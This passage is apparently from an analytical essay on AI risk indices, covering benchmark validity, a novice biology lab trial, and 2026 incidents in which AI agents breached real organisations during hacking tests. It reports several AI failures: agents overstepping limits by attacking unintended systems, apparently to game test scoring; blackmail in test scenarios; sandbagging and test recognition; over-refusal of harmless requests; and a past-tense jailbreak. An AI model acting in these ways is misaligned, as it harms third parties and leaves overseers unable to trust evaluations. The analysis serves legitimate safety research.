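*PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' safety with their popularity in blind votes by users. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), more capable models behaved more safely, especially proprietary ones. It excludes attempts that failed for lack of skill, so weak models don't score as safer because they are incompetent, as they do in AgentHarm. By contrast, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and noted preliminary evidence that more capable models are sometimes easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

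The mixed signs weaken the claim that safety scores merely repeat capability scores, as does another finding by Wang and colleagues. Among models with similar scores on general knowledge tests, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail scenarios and more than half in resistance to jailbreaks. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85 per cent of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1 per cent. AISI had also concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the developer's effort. An index that separates developers by how their models behave therefore measures a real difference between them.

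Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) raise a newer objection that is harder to answer. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers claim to measure. Two tests that both measure refusal should rank the models in a similar order. Capability tests in the same group mostly did, but for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between tests were often near zero or negative.

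Test format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than subject did. Benchmarks that use an AI model to grade free-text answers agreed with each other, while the results of a multiple-choice test of refusal resembled those of other multiple-choice tests. In a regression on both factors, sharing a format counted about twice as much as sharing a subject (0.275 against 0.138). When Desai and colleagues classified tests only as AI-graded or not, the effect of subject disappeared.

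This matters for the indices because StrongREJECT and FAR.AI's leaderboard both use AI graders. The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test could also be partly due to format, since both rely on graders from OpenAI. To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm scores with refusal rates graded by Google's Gemini, and the correlation fell only to 0.67. But those refusal rates still depend on an AI's judgment of free text.

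Desai and colleagues use BBQ, a popular test of social bias, as an example of how a test can fail to measure what it is meant to. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their scores on reasoning tests than to their scores on other bias tests.

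The best defence of tests that correlate weakly is that safety may have several distinct aspects. Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations as proof of bad tests. They point to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs, such as pulse and muscle tone, that need not go together. A risk index could combine separate measures in the same way. Concordia AI's two biological refusal tests, for example, may have given such different results only because they contain different kinds of harmful request.

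Doctors can check Apgar scores against what happens to the babies, but developers of AI risk indices have no comparable outcomes they can use to decide which tests to include or how much weight to give each one.

Only one pair of safety concepts in the study behaved as the makers intended. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, which supports the worry that refusal tests reward models for being cautious about everything.

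### The laboratory trial

At least one experiment in biology has tested what people can do with the models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

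The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They learned to handle small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured genetic material. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

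| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, completing all three core tasks, but the difference is well within chance. Its clearest success was in cell culture, where its participants also succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

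The trial results differ most from the benchmark results in cloning, the assembly of DNA. In Concordia AI's first report, two models beat human experts at planning cloning experiments. In the trial, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first orders sooner than the internet group but got the materials right about as often. Participants could use OpenAI's o4-mini, which beat the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

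AISI had found that models outperform PhD-level experts on written biology questions, and that novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. In the trial, the advantage in odds was only about 1.8 times, even for cell culture. Much of the help with written protocols does not seem to carry over to lab work.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. First, experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Second, much laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

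So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them, so it does not prove that the models were useless. The planners had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would succeed. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey also expected more than a doubling, from 12 to 27 per cent. Both forecasts were wrong about how hard the work is and how much AI helps.

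If 1,000 novices attempted the core tasks with the internet alone, about 66 would finish. With AI, the pooled model implies about 87, but the number could be anywhere from 45 to 155. That range matters for policy because the lower end would mean that AI hinders novices, while the upper end would mean that it more than doubles the number who finish.

Participants with AI also got further, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. With more than eight weeks, some of that lead might have turned into finished work. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

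The trial mostly casts doubt on the level of an index's capability scores. A model that matches experts on a benchmark may add little to what a novice can do, so a high biological score alone isn't good evidence that amateurs can now make viruses. The trial can't show whether models with higher capability scores helped more, because participants could switch freely between models. It also ran with the models' safety classifiers switched off, so it provides no evidence about the safeguard half of an index.

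A direct test would randomly assign novices to models with different scores and check whether success rises with the score. With completion rates around 6 per cent, the test would need far more than 153 people, or easier tasks.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI and METR published reports on the attack in August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them in the spring. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 and mentions an internal model.

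Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* puts GPT and Claude, the models that looked safest, under the heading "Stable low risk". Less than a year later, models from both families had got into computers that their operators had not meant them to use. This appears to be the failure that a loss-of-control index is meant to warn about.

The incidents don't contradict Concordia AI's ratings, because its report covered models from 2025 and the incidents involved later, far more capable ones, some of them unreleased. Some of these models also ran without the safeguards that ordinary users get, because testers often switch these off to measure a model's full hacking skill. A model family can also go from low to high risk within one generation under a formula that multiplies capability by lack of safety, if its skills grow and its safeguards are off.

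That defence covers the rating but not how people are likely to use it. Concordia AI described trends for whole model families, so a reader would expect a family with stable, low scores to stay low. The incidents show that a year of low scores guarantees little about the next model.

Opus 4.7 had the best score of the eight models in the Center for AI Safety's May 2026 results, and it is also among the models in Anthropic's disclosure, which goes back to April. The Center therefore can't explain the mismatch by a change of model. None of its tests checks whether an agent with permission to attack one system will leave others alone.

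The Center could reply that its score is relative, and that 34.8 is well above zero on a scale where lower is safer. The circumstances also matter. If a test is misconfigured, a model told to attack a practice network may find a route to a real one and keep attacking as instructed. That would be mainly the testers' failure, and secondarily a failure of the model's caution. Other companies' models might have done the same or worse in the same situation.

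Incident counts are also a poor way to rank developers. An incident becomes public only if a company runs demanding hacking tests on very capable agents, notices that something went wrong and discloses it. Anthropic and OpenAI do all of this. A developer that runs no such tests, or keeps quiet about the results, has no incidents on record. To compare developers fairly, outsiders would need to know how many hours each company's agents had worked and under what conditions.

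The incidents are better evidence of what the indices measure than of who is ahead. METR concluded that the agents seemed to carry out the Hugging Face attack mainly because they wanted to understand how the test scored them. Neither the Center's six tests nor the benchmarks that Concordia AI named measure this kind of test gaming. Even a perfect score on MASK would be little reassurance, since an honest agent could still break into a computer without permission.

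METR came closer in its written assessment from the spring, where it judged small rogue deployments plausible. One match between a forecast and an event is weak evidence for a method, and METR had access to internal models that index makers lack. But METR was right to ask what agents might do inside a company that had trouble supervising them.

### The evaluation gap

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which makes the fullest index, was in the report's writing group, so the index's makers probably know the problem well.

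In one study, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another study, testers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A developer who had tested only the usual wording would have missed this weakness.

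Models may also notice that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that models in experiments have deliberately underperformed. Either behavior would make an index too low. Suppose a model scores 80 for capability and 95 for safety in tests, which gives an index of 4 under the full product. If its real figures are 90 and 85, the index should be 13.5, more than three times as high.

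If all models recognised tests equally well, the ranking would not change, but the more capable models are probably better at it, and they are the ones readers most want to know about. AISI found no sign of deliberate underperformance in its transcripts from 2025, which is somewhat reassuring. That finding doesn't cover safety tests, where a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better.

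Saturated benchmarks, on which many models score close to the maximum, hide progress at the top of the scale. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks for this reason. Concordia AI's three cyber tests are nearly saturated. A plain average of the best 2025 scores on two of them and the 96 per cent that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.7 on Cybench is about 92. All later progress in hacking could then raise the score by less than a tenth, although AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubled within months. New tests solve this but make scores somewhat less comparable, and version 2.0 of the platform may already include some.

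Weak elicitation works in the same direction. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions, and an index maker with dozens of models can't do this for each one. Equal effort for every model, the usual defense, keeps the comparison fair only if all models would gain about equally from extra work.

Benchmarks also rarely distinguish between small and large failures. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues reviewed, 34 ran in sandboxes (closed test environments), and few weighted failures by severity. An index built from unweighted tests scores an agent that sends a rude message about the same as one that deletes a hospital's records, if each fails one task.

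The indices often omit the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any public model. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access, so the omission matters little for the biological and chemical domains unless someone steals the model. It matters a great deal for loss of control, because a model can act against its operators' wishes as soon as they start using it. At least one of the models in Anthropic's disclosure was internal.

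An index also doesn't account for how many people use each model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If a model with an index of 5 had 700 million users and a model with an index of 40 had one million, multiplying index by users would give the first model a total almost 90 times as large.

That calculation makes sense for accidents and for impulsive misuse, where people use whatever model they already have. It is misleading for planned attacks, because a determined attacker will look for the weakest model and needs only one. FAR.AI takes the second view in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". An index maker could publish user numbers beside the scores and let readers choose.

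A capability score does not measure how defenders use the same skill. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. If companies use such agents to fix their programs before release, successful attacks could fall even as the cyber index rises. But attackers may be able to use a new skill immediately, while a hospital may take months to install a fix. Large software companies could therefore become safer while small organisations with old systems become easier targets.
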